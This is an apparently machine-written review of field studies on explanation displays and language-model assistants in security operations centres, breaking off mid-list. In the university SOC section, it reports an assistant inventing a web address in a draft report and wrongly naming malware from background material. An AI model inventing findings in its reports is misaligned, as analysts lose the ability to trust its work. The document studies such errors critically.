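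The hospital trial avoids these problems because staff did not know they were in a study. However, every warning was correct, and the researchers did not track what happens when banners appear on genuine emails. They therefore describe their results as an upper limit on how well the warnings would work in daily use. Trials like this one can also distress staff. In an earlier round at the same hospital, 530 people who fell for the fake email answered a survey, and 60 per cent of them said they had felt moderately to extremely scared.

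## Feature-importance tools in analysts' existing software

The hospital trial counted what staff did during ordinary work instead of asking them about it. Few researchers have studied security analysts in that way, but two American laboratories have added feature-importance displays to analysts' software. These displays rank the inputs that most affected a model's verdict. Analysts at Sandia National Laboratories rarely opened the display, and the people who saw the one at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a defence research centre, found it confusing.

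### A new panel in Sandia's file scanner

Sandia's security team used a classifier that labelled PDF files and macros (small programs inside office documents) as malicious, benign or uncertain. Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues (*Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations*, 2022) added explanations for the 11 analysts who handled its alerts. An earlier paper on the project, *Considerations for Deploying xAI Tools in the Wild* (Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues, 2021), reports that the team had no tiers and that a different analyst took the lead each week. For each alert, the analyst decided whether the file still needed attention or automatic defences had already dealt with it. If the file needed deeper analysis, the analyst promoted the alert to an "event".

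Most of the cases were hard, because other tools had already removed the easily recognised malware. Accurate detectors often disagreed about the remaining files.

Analysts worked mainly in an incident-tracking system, which showed the classifier's label next to most of the other information they needed. The researchers put the explanation in a different program, a file scanner written by Sandia, inside a menu that analysts had to expand. The display used TreeSHAP to rank the ten features that most influenced the label, with red bars for features that pointed towards malware and green bars for those that pointed away from it. The layout of an older explanation display made it hard to use quickly. The researchers ran a day of training so that analysts could find the new display.

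Code added to the scanner measured use by recording when an analyst clicked on the explanation or hovered over it. The incident-tracking system already recorded who viewed each alert, when, and whether they promoted it. Scripts matched the two sets of records by file and replaced usernames with scrambled codes.

Logging suits a SOC because it takes none of the analysts' time and many security teams are wary of outsiders. The review board classed the project as an improvement to an existing tool rather than research on human subjects. Most commercial products keep similar records, so other SOCs could probably repeat much of the project without writing their own software.

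The researchers logged 36 days before the change and 43 days after it. Over the whole period the classifier triggered 2,834 alerts, about 36 a day, and analysts promoted 17 of them.

| | Before the new display | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Events | 9 | 8 |
| Events where an analyst opened the explanation | 2 | 2 |
| Minutes each of those events stayed open | 48 and 121 | 52 and 1,396 |
| Median minutes open, other closed events | 36 | 8 |
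| Analyst agreed with the classifier's label | 9 of 9 | 6 of 7 |

(After the change, one event was still open, and the classifier was uncertain about another.)

The researchers also sent the 11 analysts 16 questions about trust and satisfaction, and one replied. The 2021 paper's abstract nevertheless states that the explanations increased trust, while the 2022 paper says only that they were intended to.

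### What 17 events can show

The two events in which an analyst viewed the old display stayed open for an average of 85 minutes, compared with 724 minutes for the two in which an analyst viewed the new one. The new display's average is higher because one event stayed open for 23 hours. The other stayed open for 52 minutes, so the new display looks faster if the 23-hour event is excluded.

Time open also differs from time worked, since an event can stay open overnight. Before the change, one event stayed open for 21 days, and nobody opened its explanation. Because of that event, the average time open in that period was 4,410 minutes for events whose explanations nobody opened. The same reasoning would therefore imply that opening the old display saved three days.

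Medians are less sensitive to one long event, but they can also be misleading. The median fell from 36 minutes to 8 among events where nobody opened an explanation, and the new display cannot have caused that drop.

All four events with an opened explanation lasted at least 48 minutes, while nine of the other 12 closed events lasted less than 40. Analysts may open explanations mainly when a case is hard, so explained events could take longer even if the explanations saved time. To make the comparison fair, researchers would have to choose at random which alerts come with an explanation, not just study more events. Nyre-Yu and colleagues warn that their time comparisons may be unreliable.

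The figures for use are nearly as uncertain. If analysts opened the explanation for 2 of 8 events, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 65 per cent. Detecting a rise from 25 to 50 per cent would take about 55 events, or about eight months of logging, both before and after the change.

The other 2,817 alerts could have given a clearer answer much sooner, but the paper reports the use of explanations only for the 17 events. It does not show how often analysts looked at an explanation before closing an alert.

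The 2022 abstract also states that the explanations did not improve the accuracy of decisions. The logs cannot support this claim, because they record whether the analyst agreed with the classifier but not whether either was right. Analysts promoted 11 files that the classifier had called benign, so something other than the label must have made them look further. In the end they agreed with the classifier on ten of the 11. High agreement could mean that analysts deferred to the classifier, or that they investigated and found it was right.

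### Why the explanations stayed closed

Nyre-Yu and colleagues partly blame the display's location. To see the reason for an alert, analysts had to leave the alert screen, open the scanner and expand a menu. Some analysts said they did not use the display because they had missed the training. In slides presenting the study, Morris (2022) calls the deployment a failure because of the lack of use, but says only that switching between programs may have contributed.

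The researchers consider the analysts' task a deeper problem. They had assumed that understanding the classifier's reasoning would help with triage, but came to call this "a false premise". Analysts had to decide whether a file was dangerous, which did not require checking why one detector had reached its verdict. The classifier was one of several detectors, which often contradicted one another. Analysts could look at the file itself, or at summaries that colleagues had improved in response to the analysts' comments. The researchers add that following the same manual steps for every alert, whichever detector raised it, may keep analysts consistent and help prevent bias.

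Analysts also seemed to trust the classifier already. The project had started from the idea that analysts are sceptical of automated tools and that explanations would reassure them. But by then the classifier was a familiar part of their work, and the explanations were new. People in high-stakes work are slow to adopt new tools, so the analysts may have been sceptical of the explanations themselves.

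The logs cannot show which of these reasons mattered most, because analysts could leave an explanation unopened either because it was awkwardly placed or because it was not useful. Analysts also opened the older display for only two of nine events, so the low use did not begin with the new design. The paper mentions further investigation into what analysts relied on but does not describe it.

Sandia's weekly rota would allow a better test. In randomly chosen weeks the explanation could appear on the main screen, and in the others it could stay in the scanner. Analysts would see about 250 alerts each week, and the existing logs could be used to count how often they opened the explanation. If use stayed low even on the main screen, the task would be a more likely cause than the explanation's location.

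### What the people who maintained the model wanted

The researchers then showed the display to three of the people who maintained the classifier and interviewed each for an hour. One had helped create the models, one also worked as an analyst, and the third built, tested and regularly retrained the classifiers. Unlike the analysts, they needed to know when and why the model was wrong, because they had to decide which cases to add to its training data.

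They did not want the display as it was. All three said that it lacked a confidence figure and that the verdict would be hard to judge critically without one. They also asked for the total weight of evidence for and against malware, because the display showed only ten of several hundred features.

Without the totals, a chart of ten features can make malware seem far more probable than the classifier estimated, even if every bar is accurate. Suppose the ten features add up to 2.2 in log-odds. Starting from even odds, that would mean a 90 per cent probability of malware. If 200 features not on the chart each subtract 0.01, the total falls to 0.2 and the probability to 55 per cent, but the chart looks exactly the same.

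The maintainers also wanted to filter the features, see all of them when necessary, and find similar files. They asked for definitions, because a name like "pdf text keyword view" could mean several things. They also wanted to see what in the file had triggered each feature. The display listed features without linking them to the PDF, so an analyst had to open the file separately and search for the evidence. A tool that highlighted the suspicious text in the document would let analysts check the evidence, which may be more useful than a better chart.

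The interviews showed that the main maintainer trusted the analysts' decisions more than the model's, while the analysts tended to agree with the model. If analysts sometimes agree without checking, the maintainer may be treating their agreement as independent evidence that the model was right.

These wishes come from three people with different jobs in one organisation, and Nyre-Yu and colleagues caution against generalising from them. The researchers did not build the improved display, so it is unknown whether the maintainers would have used it.

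### Highlights on source code at MIT Lincoln Laboratory

*More Questions than Answers?* (Suh, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool at MIT Lincoln Laboratory for analysts who test software. A neural network estimated whether each Python file implemented machine learning, so that analysts could find code that might need extra testing. Analysts first saw a table of confidence scores, and the web application then used SHAP and LIME to highlight the words in a file that counted for or against the classification.

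The researchers included both SHAP and LIME as a safeguard, hoping that together they would give more robust explanations. In some cases, SHAP marked words as strong support for the verdict while LIME marked the same words as strong evidence against it. This was the researchers' biggest difficulty, and it confused users. The researchers suggest that it could also make users distrust the model, even though it was the two explanation methods that disagreed with each other. Such disagreements were common in the technical tests described earlier, and a reader cannot tell from the highlights which method is right.

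Analysts and developers also had trouble separating the model from its explanation. After the researchers clarified the difference, analysts tended to expect SHAP and LIME to retrain the model and correct its mistakes without human help. A SHAP value only describes the model's output, so someone still has to decide that a reason is bad and change the model or its data.

The highlights did help people notice odd behaviour in the model. One user asked whether it should rely on words like "def" and "print", which appear in all kinds of Python programs. The model also gave an example file named "uses_np_no_ml.py" a score of 87.4 per cent for machine learning, though the name suggests that the file uses numpy, a common library for numerical work, and contains no machine learning. The researchers mention numpy as a word the model associated with machine learning, so highlighting it could have pointed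 the developers to a possible cause of the high score.

Users and managers said that any explanation was helpful and made them more confident in using AI, but they found it a burden to go through the highlighted words in every file and wanted a higher-level summary. These impressions come from demonstrations, with no formal evaluation. The researchers do not report the number of participants and did not measure speed or accuracy, so the case is evidence of how people can misunderstand such displays, but not of how often they do or whether their decisions suffer.

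Most explanation methods lack even this kind of informal evidence. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Smith and colleagues, 2025) reports a later search that found 18,254 papers on explainable or interpretable AI, of which 128 included a study with people. The search may have missed some papers because it relied on keywords.

### Who questions the model, and at which step

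The two cases suggest that a team should find out who doubts the model's verdicts, and when, before it builds an explanation. At Sandia, the maintainers doubted them. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) had reported the same pattern in other organisations, where most explanations in use helped machine-learning engineers debug their models. At MIT Lincoln Laboratory, analysts did question the model, but only its developers could act on the question about "def" and "print".

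Analysts may still want the model's reasons in particular cases. Sandia's analysts opened the new display for two events, one of which was the only event the classifier labelled "uncertain". One event doesn't establish a pattern, but a SOC could try showing explanations only when the classifier is unsure or disagrees with another detector. Sandia's analysts also had to write down why a file was malicious, so some might open an explanation after deciding, to help with the report. Logs with exact times could separate these uses, which need different designs because an explanation opened after the decision can't improve it.

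The clearest evidence that timing matters comes from software engineering. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (2019) describes Infer, a program that looks for bugs in code without running it. At first Facebook ran Infer every night, and the Infer team assigned 20 to 30 of the reported bugs to programmers. Almost nobody fixed them, although the team believed that fewer than 20 per cent of the reports were false alarms. The team then had Infer post its findings as comments while colleagues were reviewing new code. Programmers fixed over 70 per cent of the bugs reported this way, though the analysis and its false-alarm rate were the same.

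Facebook's programmers explained that a nightly list made them drop what they were doing and recall a different problem, while a comment during review was about code they already had in mind. Unlike the list, the comments covered only problems in new code, so some of the improvement may come from reporting bugs to the person who had just written them. Infer's reports are also easier to act on than a list of SHAP values, since they point to a line of code that the programmer can fix.

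For serious security flaws, Facebook uses a related tool, Zoncolan, that alerts the security engineer on duty instead of the programmer. The engineer sees the warning before the code goes into use and decides whether to comment on the programmer's change, so the programmer does not have to judge the warning alone.

### Which screen, and at what cost in time

An explanation can take more time than it saves if analysts have to switch programs to read it. Suppose an analyst handles 36 alerts a day, as at Sandia, and one explanation in 20 saves ten minutes of investigation, for a total of 18 minutes a day. If switching programs and reading an explanation takes 40 seconds, reading all of them takes 24 minutes, and the analyst is right to ignore them. If the explanation is on the main screen and takes ten seconds to read, reading all of them takes six minutes, and the analyst saves 12 minutes overall.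 These figures are illustrative, and explanations can slow analysts down even on the screen they already work in, as they did for the fraud analysts described earlier.

Confidence scores are quicker to read, and analysts seem to use them. In *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019), SHAP explanations affected how people processed a classifier's alerts but did not significantly improve their performance, and the model's confidence score remained a leading source of evidence. All three of Sandia's maintainers missed having a confidence score in the new display. Before adding a feature chart, a SOC could check whether its analysts can already see a well-calibrated confidence score.

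Putting explanations in software people already use does not make up for an inaccurate detector. *Closing the Gap* (2024) tested DeepVulGuard, a tool that finds and explains vulnerabilities inside the code editor. Seventeen professional developers at Microsoft used it on their own projects. The explanations often described problems that did not exist, and the researchers concluded that such tools were not yet practical because they raised too many false alarms and suggested fixes that did not apply.

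In a later study in a commercial SOC, *A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert Investigation Process*, Kersten, Beelen and colleagues (2025) added a different kind of help to the main screen, a panel above the SIEM's list of alerts. Its tabs covered what the detection rule looks for, related alerts, the behaviour of the computer involved, and evidence of an attack. The panel filled in some of these facts automatically and offered ready-made searches for others, such as how often the same alert had fired before.

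Four junior analysts used the panel in 36 investigations. On alerts from real attacks, they always looked at related or earlier alerts, while a previous group without the panel had done so half the time. The analysts with the panel also needed fewer steps, a median of 5.5 compared with 8. On harmless alerts, the panel did not reduce the number of steps, and some analysts kept looking for evidence after they had enough to close the alert.

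The result fits Sandia's experience, because the panel gave analysts the information they already used for triage and put it where they worked. The researchers asked the analysts to use the panel, so the result does not show that they would have chosen to. Kersten and colleagues also counted the information and steps in each investigation, not the correct verdicts. They point out that the SOCs that hosted an earlier research project stopped using its tools once the study ended.

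In 2026, Ndichu and colleagues identified the most persistent barriers to explainable AI in SOCs as poor integration with existing tools, formats that do not match the concepts analysts work with, and the extra load during live investigations. Sandia had encountered the first two by 2022.

Some researchers now learn analysts' work before designing tools for it. Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Disruptive Disruption*, cite the low use at Sandia as a warning. Two of them spent six months in a corporate SOC, handled alerts themselves, and built language-model tools with the analysts. One tool, which helps write log searches, came from a difficulty the researchers noticed only while doing the job. A month after they left, two of the three analysts they asked said the tools were still in use. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) likewise describes an assistant that analysts could choose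 to use on live tickets. Hahn's follow-up relied on what analysts said. Usage logs like Sandia's would have shown how often they used the tools and on which alerts.

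## Language-model assistants in working security operations centres

The panel that Kersten and colleagues tested displayed facts beside an alert, but analysts still had to write up each case. More recent assistants use a language model both to look up the facts and to draft the report. The fullest account of one in daily use is *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, in which Banstola, Al Faisal and colleagues describe 14 months of fieldwork in a large university's SOC. Two doctoral students joined the SOC as Tier 1 analysts, worked regular shifts, and built an assistant around the routine they learned.

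Most of the SOC's analysts are students who work 10 to 20 hours a week. For the last four months of the fieldwork, the researchers offered the assistant to analysts whom the managers considered experienced. These analysts could ignore it, and they remained responsible for every ticket they closed.

### One investigation, step by step

Many of the SOC's alerts concern traffic between a campus machine and a suspicious outside address. The analyst has to find out what the address is, which machine contacted it and who owns that machine. The answers are in separate systems, so analysts spend much of a shift copying values between browser tabs. Deciding whether an alert is a real attack takes a small fraction of the time. The researchers therefore automated the copying and left the decision to the analyst.

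An investigation typically runs as follows:

1. The analyst enters a ticket number, and the assistant retrieves the alert.
2. The assistant looks up the outside address in several reputation services, which keep records of addresses and files that attackers have used.
3. It searches the SIEM for the campus machine that communicated with that address around the time of the alert.
4. Campus network addresses pass from one device to another, so it checks which device was using the address at that moment.
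5. It looks up the device's registered owner.
6. It drafts a report in the SOC's usual format, with an assessment, a recommendation and the supporting evidence.
7. The analyst reads the draft, edits it or asks for more work, and files the final report.

The language model uses the result of each lookup to choose the next one, whereas ordinary automation would follow a fixed script. The model continues until it has enough information to draft the report. The screen shows every lookup with its raw result, so an analyst can trace a sentence in the draft back to its source.

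The assistant has read-only access, so it cannot close a ticket, disable an account or block an address. An investigation that goes wrong wastes a few minutes but changes nothing. The model, usually GLM-4.7-Flash, is small enough to run on one machine inside the SOC, which keeps the names of students and staff on the university's own network.

### What analysts kept from the drafts

Six of the ten analysts then at the SOC used the assistant, on 108 tickets dated up to 31 July 2026. Three of the six handled 100 of those tickets. The researchers compared each of the assistant's drafts with the report the analyst filed. Analysts kept some or all of the draft's text in 98 tickets (91 per cent), its verdict in 72 (67 per cent) and its recommendation in 74 (69 per cent).

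The figure for recommendations includes 38 drafts that called the alert harmless and proposed no action, so analysts had nothing to remove. In the other 70 drafts, analysts kept 36 recommendations, or 51 per cent.

| Verdict in the draft | Tickets | Closed as harmless | Left uncertain | Closed as malicious | Recommendation removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 38 | 38 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain | 40 | 26 | 12 | 2 | 24 |
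| Malicious | 30 | 7 | 1 | 22 | 10 |

(Some of these counts follow arithmetically from the paper's totals.)

Analysts at the university often overruled "malicious" verdicts and usually settled "uncertain" ones themselves, but they never overruled any of the 38 "harmless" verdicts. Those 38 may all have been right, since most alerts are harmless and these analysts knew the network. But the professional analysts in Bono's trial often accepted wrong "harmless" verdicts that had been planted, and none were planted at the university to test whether analysts there would catch them.

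Banstola and colleagues also scored how similar each draft was to the filed report, and the median was 96.7 per cent. The scoring method compares the words in the two texts and ignores their order. A report that an analyst wrote from scratch still scored about 50 per cent, because it named the same addresses and machines. The method also gives 100 per cent whenever one text contains every word of the other, so a report can get full marks even if the analyst cut the draft to its first paragraph or added three paragraphs to it. The high median shows that analysts seldom reworded drafts, but they shortened 41 drafts and added substantial text to 26 reports.

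Most scores were either very high or fairly low, with 59 tickets at 95 per cent or above and 28 below 75. Analysts seem to have decided quickly whether a draft was usable and written their own report when it was not. When they removed the recommendation, they usually kept the investigation behind it.

### Screenshots of the sources

The first version of the assistant reported its lookup results in words. The results were correct, but analysts would not accept them, and one repeated every lookup by hand. On 28 May the researchers began attaching a screenshot of the web page behind each lookup. The model handles only text, so it cannot fake a screenshot, and analysts can see what a reputation service reported. By the verification-cost account, a check this easy should make analysts much more willing to accept an assistant's work.

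The assistant's share of the SOC's tickets was near zero in the first four weeks and averaged 47.9 per cent over the last four weeks on record, with a peak of 65.4 per cent. Analysts filed all of the pictures in 78 of the 105 tickets after the change, and some of them in another 17. Banstola and colleagues conclude that being able to verify the output quickly is the key to adoption.

The evidence for that is weaker than the rise in use suggests. The median similarity score rose from 50.0 to 96.7 per cent, but this compares only three tickets from before the screenshots with 105 from after. The four weeks of heavy use began around 15 July, and the researchers also introduced a new layout for the drafts on 17 July, when the analysts had already had weeks of practice. Changes in who was on shift also moved the weekly figures up and down.

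Attaching screenshots to the draft also saved analysts from having to take them. Reports at this SOC had always included screenshots, so an analyst who accepted an early draft still had to open each page and capture it. Analysts may have adopted the draft with screenshots because it was easier to check, because it was ready to file, or both. A record of whether they opened the screenshots before filing would help to separate these explanations.

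A screenshot confirms what a page contained, but the analyst may need to know more. One analyst saw from a screenshot that the assistant's search in Microsoft Defender, a security product, had found nothing only because it covered a single type of log. A less careful analyst might have taken the empty result as evidence that nothing had happened.

In another ticket, the alert linked to a page about a piece of password-stealing malware as background on the detection rule. The assistant wrongly treated the malware as if it were on the student's or employee's machine, looked up its fingerprint in a reputation service, and named it in the draft. The lookup was real, so a screenshot of it would have been genuine despite the mistake. The analyst closed the ticket as harmless.

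### Analysts' own instructions

The assistant's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before it starts on a request, sets out the order of the lookups, when to abandon a line of inquiry, and how to lay out the report. Analysts handle the same kind of alert in different ways. Some check every outside address first, while others identify the machine first and skip the reputation services if the traffic has an ordinary explanation. The researchers therefore let analysts write their own instructions, save several versions and switch between them.

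| Instructions in use | Tickets | Median similarity of draft and report | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original default | 38 | 69.8% | 76.1% |
| Default with a revised layout | 15 | 94.2% | 89.0% |
| Analyst's own | 55 | 98.2% | 91.1% |

The revised default changed only the layout of the report, yet its median is close to the median for instructions analysts wrote themselves. Much of the gain may therefore come from laying out drafts the way analysts wanted rather than from better investigations. Analysts also chose which instructions to use, and those who wrote their own were probably the ones who liked the assistant most, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the instructions from differences between the analysts.

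Analysts also steered the assistant mainly by writing instructions. The researchers had expected them to correct it in conversation, but analysts sent follow-up messages on only 17 of the 108 tickets, most often to ask for raw evidence or a different format. They discarded the draft's text entirely on 24 per cent of those 17 tickets and 7 per cent of the rest.

Personal instructions can make an assistant repeat its user's mistakes. An analyst who habitually stops looking when traffic resembles a software update can tell the assistant to stop there too. The assistant's drafts will then agree with the analyst more often, which raises their similarity score, but the assistant will miss the attacks that the analyst would have missed. An assistant that works differently from its user is more annoying but more likely to catch the user's mistakes. A SOC could keep some of that benefit by letting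 analysts change the layout freely while requiring the same minimum set of lookups for everyone.

*A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar change during fieldwork at a corporate SOC. The researchers' tool for writing log searches at first learned from the security vendor's published examples and one example from the researchers. Searches that did not draw on the researchers' example were worse, and analysts complained. The tool also made up values because it had no convenient way to take in an alert's details.

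The researchers added a box for pasting logs, and the SOC's director told analysts to contribute searches from their own work. Analysts then reported using the tool more often. The better examples probably helped, and the director's visible support may have helped too.

Rules about data limited the usefulness of another of Hahn's tools, which finds computers that have stopped reporting to the security software. During the project, the company's AI governance team did not approve letting the model fetch data from internal systems automatically, so analysts had to supply it by hand, which removed most of the benefit.

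### Cloudflare tunnels and local knowledge

Of the 26 "uncertain" drafts that analysts at the university closed as harmless, 15 came from the same detection rule. The rule raises an alert when a campus machine contacts a web address made of four common words joined by hyphens. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, assigns addresses of this form to its tunnels, which make a service on a private computer reachable from outside. Some attackers use these tunnels to control machines they have broken into.

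The assistant's lookups could not show whether a given tunnel belonged to an attacker, so the draft left the question open. The analysts knew that students on this network run their own devices and that it is not unusual for a student to set up a tunnel, but none of the systems the assistant could search contained this information.

Analysts need local knowledge to estimate the base rate. Suppose one in 200 tunnel alerts on campus is an attack, compared with one in five at a bank whose staff have no reason to use tunnels. If the lookups find nothing suspicious, and this halves the odds of an attack, the probability falls to about 0.25 per cent on campus and 11 per cent at the bank. An analyst could sensibly close the campus alert and investigate the bank's, although both drafts would contain identical evidence.

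A SOC could let the assistant search old tickets and report how many tunnel alerts turned out to be attacks. That number would depend on how carefully earlier analysts had investigated the alerts. Analysts also deleted the statement of uncertainty from the assistant's drafts before closing 26 tickets as harmless, so those verdicts would look certain to anyone counting them later.

Analysts can also give the assistant local information that is too general. One told it that everything under the university's domain "is not malicious". This is true of most of the university's servers, but an assistant that followed it would also clear an attacker who had taken one over.

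### Agreement without an independent check

Banstola and colleagues argue that their findings reduce the concern that analysts will trust an AI without checking it. Analysts changed verdicts, removed recommendations, and added at least one screenshot of their own in 51 of the 108 tickets. One analyst discovered that the assistant had invented a web address by asking it where the address had come from. The address fitted the pattern in the alert, and nothing in the draft distinguished it from a real finding. The researchers recorded no other fabrication.

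Nobody independently established which verdicts were right. Analysts would have kept most of the text in sound drafts whether they checked every draft or pasted it in without reading, so the 91 per cent figure does not show whether their trust was justified or they relied on the assistant too much. Without knowing which verdicts were right, the researchers also could not calculate either share in the reliance formula.

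The disagreements are also hard to score. In its drafts, the assistant labelled seven tickets "malicious" that analysts labelled "harmless". The researchers found that one was a clear error by the assistant, the malware case described above, and considered the other six matters of judgement. Four of those six involved incoming traffic that the firewall had already blocked. The assistant labelled it malicious because it matched the signatures of attackers' control servers, while the analysts labelled it harmless because it needed no action.

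A check would not take much work. An experienced analyst could redo a random sample of the tickets that others had closed as harmless, without seeing the draft or the verdict. If a check of n tickets finds no errors, the true error rate is probably below about 3/n (the rule of three). Finding no errors in all 38 tickets would put the rate below about 8 per cent. Showing that it is below 1 per cent would take about 300 tickets with no errors.

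Analysts also chose which tickets to give the assistant, so they may have picked the kinds that it handled well. The people who built it worked alongside the analysts, answered their questions, and later coded the records. Two coders agreed on more than 99 per cent of their decisions, which shows that they applied the same definitions, but an outsider might have chosen different ones. The colleague who told the tool's builder "It's hard to find a critique" may also have been being polite.

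The analysts may have been unusually careful, because the assistant was not an official tool and they used it at their own risk. They had also learned to investigate by hand before they received it. The researchers called the assistant the Companion, and towards the end one of the heaviest users told them, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." Later students could start with the assistant on their first day, and would then get less practice in the lookups that taught these analysts what normal traffic looks like.

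### How much time the assistant saved

Banstola and colleagues estimate that the assistant cut the time its three main users spent on each ticket by 30 to 50 per cent. The researchers measured the time from loading a ticket into the assistant to closing it. They had no such record for tickets done by hand, so they asked the analysts how long those took.

| Analyst | Tickets | Median minutes with the assistant | Own estimate of minutes by hand |
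|---|---|---|---|
| A2 | 42 | 9.9 | 10 to 20 |
| A3 | 39 | 7.6 | About 15, and up to 60 for a new kind of ticket |
| A5 | 19 | 20.6 | 8 for a routine ticket, 20 to 30 for a complex one |

Compared with these estimates, A3's time fell by about half and A2's by between 1 and 50 per cent. A5 took longer with the assistant than the estimate for a routine ticket, but said that the assistant saved ten minutes per ticket. That saving is impossible on a ticket that takes eight minutes.

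The measured times include interruptions, so they overstate how long analysts worked with the assistant. The comparison could still favour the assistant if analysts gave it their easier tickets. Recording when analysts start on a ticket without the assistant, and choosing at random which tickets the assistant drafts, would give a much better estimate.

A2 also said that the assistant took over the procedural steps, which left more time to examine the ticket in depth. If other analysts use the time in the same way, the assistant could improve decisions without reducing the time spent on each ticket.

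### Questions typed into a chatbot

*LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) is an older study that covers more people and a simpler tool. It analysed 3,090 questions that 45 analysts sent to GPT-4 over ten months, from May 2023 to March 2024. (This is Ronal Singh, not Raghvendra Singh, who interviewed professionals about explanation load.) The analysts worked for eSentire, a company that monitors other organisations' networks. They typed or pasted material into a browser window, and the model had no access to the internet or any of the SOC's systems.

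About 31 per cent of the questions concerned commands, often in the form "what does this do?" Another 22 per cent concerned wording, such as correcting the grammar of an incident description, and 11 per cent concerned code. Of the conversations with more than one question, three-quarters had only two or three.

Analysts asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious, in only about 4 per cent of their questions. Singh and colleagues infer that analysts prefer evidence and want to make the decision themselves. They advise designers to show evidence first and leave out labels such as "malicious" when analysts are investigating. Their inference is consistent with the results at the university, where analysts kept the assistant's text far more often than its verdict.

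The 4 per cent may also reflect how little basis GPT-4 had for a verdict, since it had no access to the surrounding logs and company rules barred analysts from pasting in confidential data. Analysts may also have received judgements without asking for them, because GPT-4's explanations of commands often pointed out suspicious behaviour, described the risk and recommended what to do next. For example, an analyst who asked what a command does might be told that it attempts to log in without a password.

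Use varied widely between analysts, as it did at the university. One analyst sent about 600 questions, and 34 of the 45 used the model only lightly. Use grew from fewer than ten questions a day in the summer of 2023 to more than 30 in early 2024, mostly because of 11 analysts. Thirteen analysts stopped using the model within two months. Three of them had just run into a problem, such as two wrong answers in a row or a refusal, but most of the others showed no sign of frustration.

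Singh and colleagues did not measure speed or accuracy, so the logs show what analysts chose to ask but not whether the answers helped. Volunteers may also have tried the model because it was new. *AI cybersecurity study*, a page from CSIRO, the Australian research agency that worked with eSentire, announces a follow-up with two years of data and analysts' own accounts of their experience.

Field studies of such tools have mostly covered one organisation at a time. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) lists Singh's study and Hahn's fieldwork as single-organisation, and the university study also covered only one. The 2026 paper draws on interviews with 25 practitioners at several organisations, which gives a broader range of opinion than a single SOC could. However, all 25 had already used language models, and interviews cannot show what analysts do with a draft.

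### Summaries that leave things out

The university's analysts could check a draft's contents more easily than they could spot omissions. *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* (Kramer, Rosique and colleagues, 2025) reports controlled experiments on this problem with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents. Summaries that a language model wrote alone often omitted critical details or contained factual errors. When analysts worked with the model, the summaries could be more readable and consistent, and took less effort to write.

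Omissions are hard to find by checking a summary, because every sentence in it may be true and the screenshots show only the lookups the assistant made. At the university, analysts pointed out a missed step in four tickets and filled in missing details about a device, its user or the traffic in 12. Analysts who know the routine will notice such gaps, but newcomers may not.

Hahn and colleagues tried to show readers what information was missing from the incident accounts that their tool drafts. They instructed the model to write "Not available in provided data" instead of guessing a detail, and to list missing data and assumptions in a separate part of the report. This works only for details the report's template asks for. A similar approach for alert triage would be a checklist of the lookups each type of alert requires, with the skipped ones marked.

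### Microsoft's studies of its own assistant

Microsoft has the largest datasets on assistants in live use, and it sells the product it evaluates. In *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity*, Bono, Grana and Xu (2024), all of Microsoft, studied Security Copilot, a language-model assistant that summarises incidents, explains scripts, suggests responses and writes log searches. They compared 89 organisations that had adopted it with 88 similar ones that had not, using 95,522 incidents from March to August 2024. They measured the time from when an analyst first opened an incident to when someone marked it resolved.

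Their method, difference-in-differences, compares the change among adopters with the change among non-adopters. If the average time falls from 60 to 50 minutes among adopters and rises from 60 to 70 among non-adopters, the estimated reduction is 1 − (50/60) ÷ (70/60), or 29 per cent. Part of that reduction comes from the non-adopters getting slower. Counting their slowdown is reasonable if incidents became harder for everyone, but misleading if something else slowed only the non-adopters.

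In the third month after adoption, incidents took 30 per cent less time than the comparison predicted (p = 0.049). Adopters were about 3 per cent slower in the first month and 13 per cent faster in the second, but neither difference was significant. Given the standard error, the true reduction in the third month could be anywhere from almost nothing to about half. Bono and colleagues suggest that organisations need time to learn the tool, which is plausible, but they note that the data do not rule out other explanations for the delay.

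Organisations also chose whether to buy Security Copilot, and one that bought it after a budget increase might have hired more analysts in the same month. The researchers acknowledge this and add that the buyers were probably the organisations with the most to gain. They limited the main analysis to incidents resolved within 12 hours and to adopters that had used the tool at least 200 times, so the estimate excludes organisations that bought it but rarely used it.

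The study did not record whether analysts resolved the incidents correctly. Analysts would finish sooner if a summary helped them understand a case, but also if they accepted a misleading summary and stopped investigating. A SOC cannot tell which of these happened from a shorter resolution time alone.

Microsoft's randomised trials measure accuracy, but in artificial settings. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators* (2024) reports a trial in which the company gave half of a group of IT administrators access to the assistant. Those with access were about 35 per cent more accurate and took about 30 per cent less time on the tasks. The participants managed devices, accounts and access policies and did not triage alerts, so the trial is indirect evidence for a SOC.

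In their survey of alert-screening research, Ndichu and colleagues class both a Microsoft trial of Security Copilot and Singh's study as production evidence from a vendor or a preprint, which they rank below peer-reviewed interventions that include analysts. Singh's paper has since appeared at a peer-reviewed conference, the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, but it still lacks outcome data.

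## Feedback from analysts: correcting and updating the model

An analyst who corrects an assistant's draft fixes one report, but the detector that raised the alert will repeat its mistake unless someone changes it. A careless change can stop the false alarm but also make the detector miss a real attack.

### One correction, from alert to release

Suppose a company's own vulnerability scanner probes the machines on its network every Sunday. An additive model like the one for logins starts from a base score of −4.0. It adds 3.2 for this probing, known as a port scan, and 1.3 because the scan comes from inside the network, where an intruder may control a machine. The total of 0.5 is a probability of 0.62, above the alert threshold of 0.5. A correction then goes through eight steps:

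1. **Alert.** The detector flags the scan.
2. **Explanation.** The tool shows the analyst the two contributions.
3. **Verdict and reason.** The analyst finds the machine in the equipment register, closes the alert as harmless, and writes "our own scanner, on schedule".
4. **Review.** A maintainer checks the verdict and the reason.
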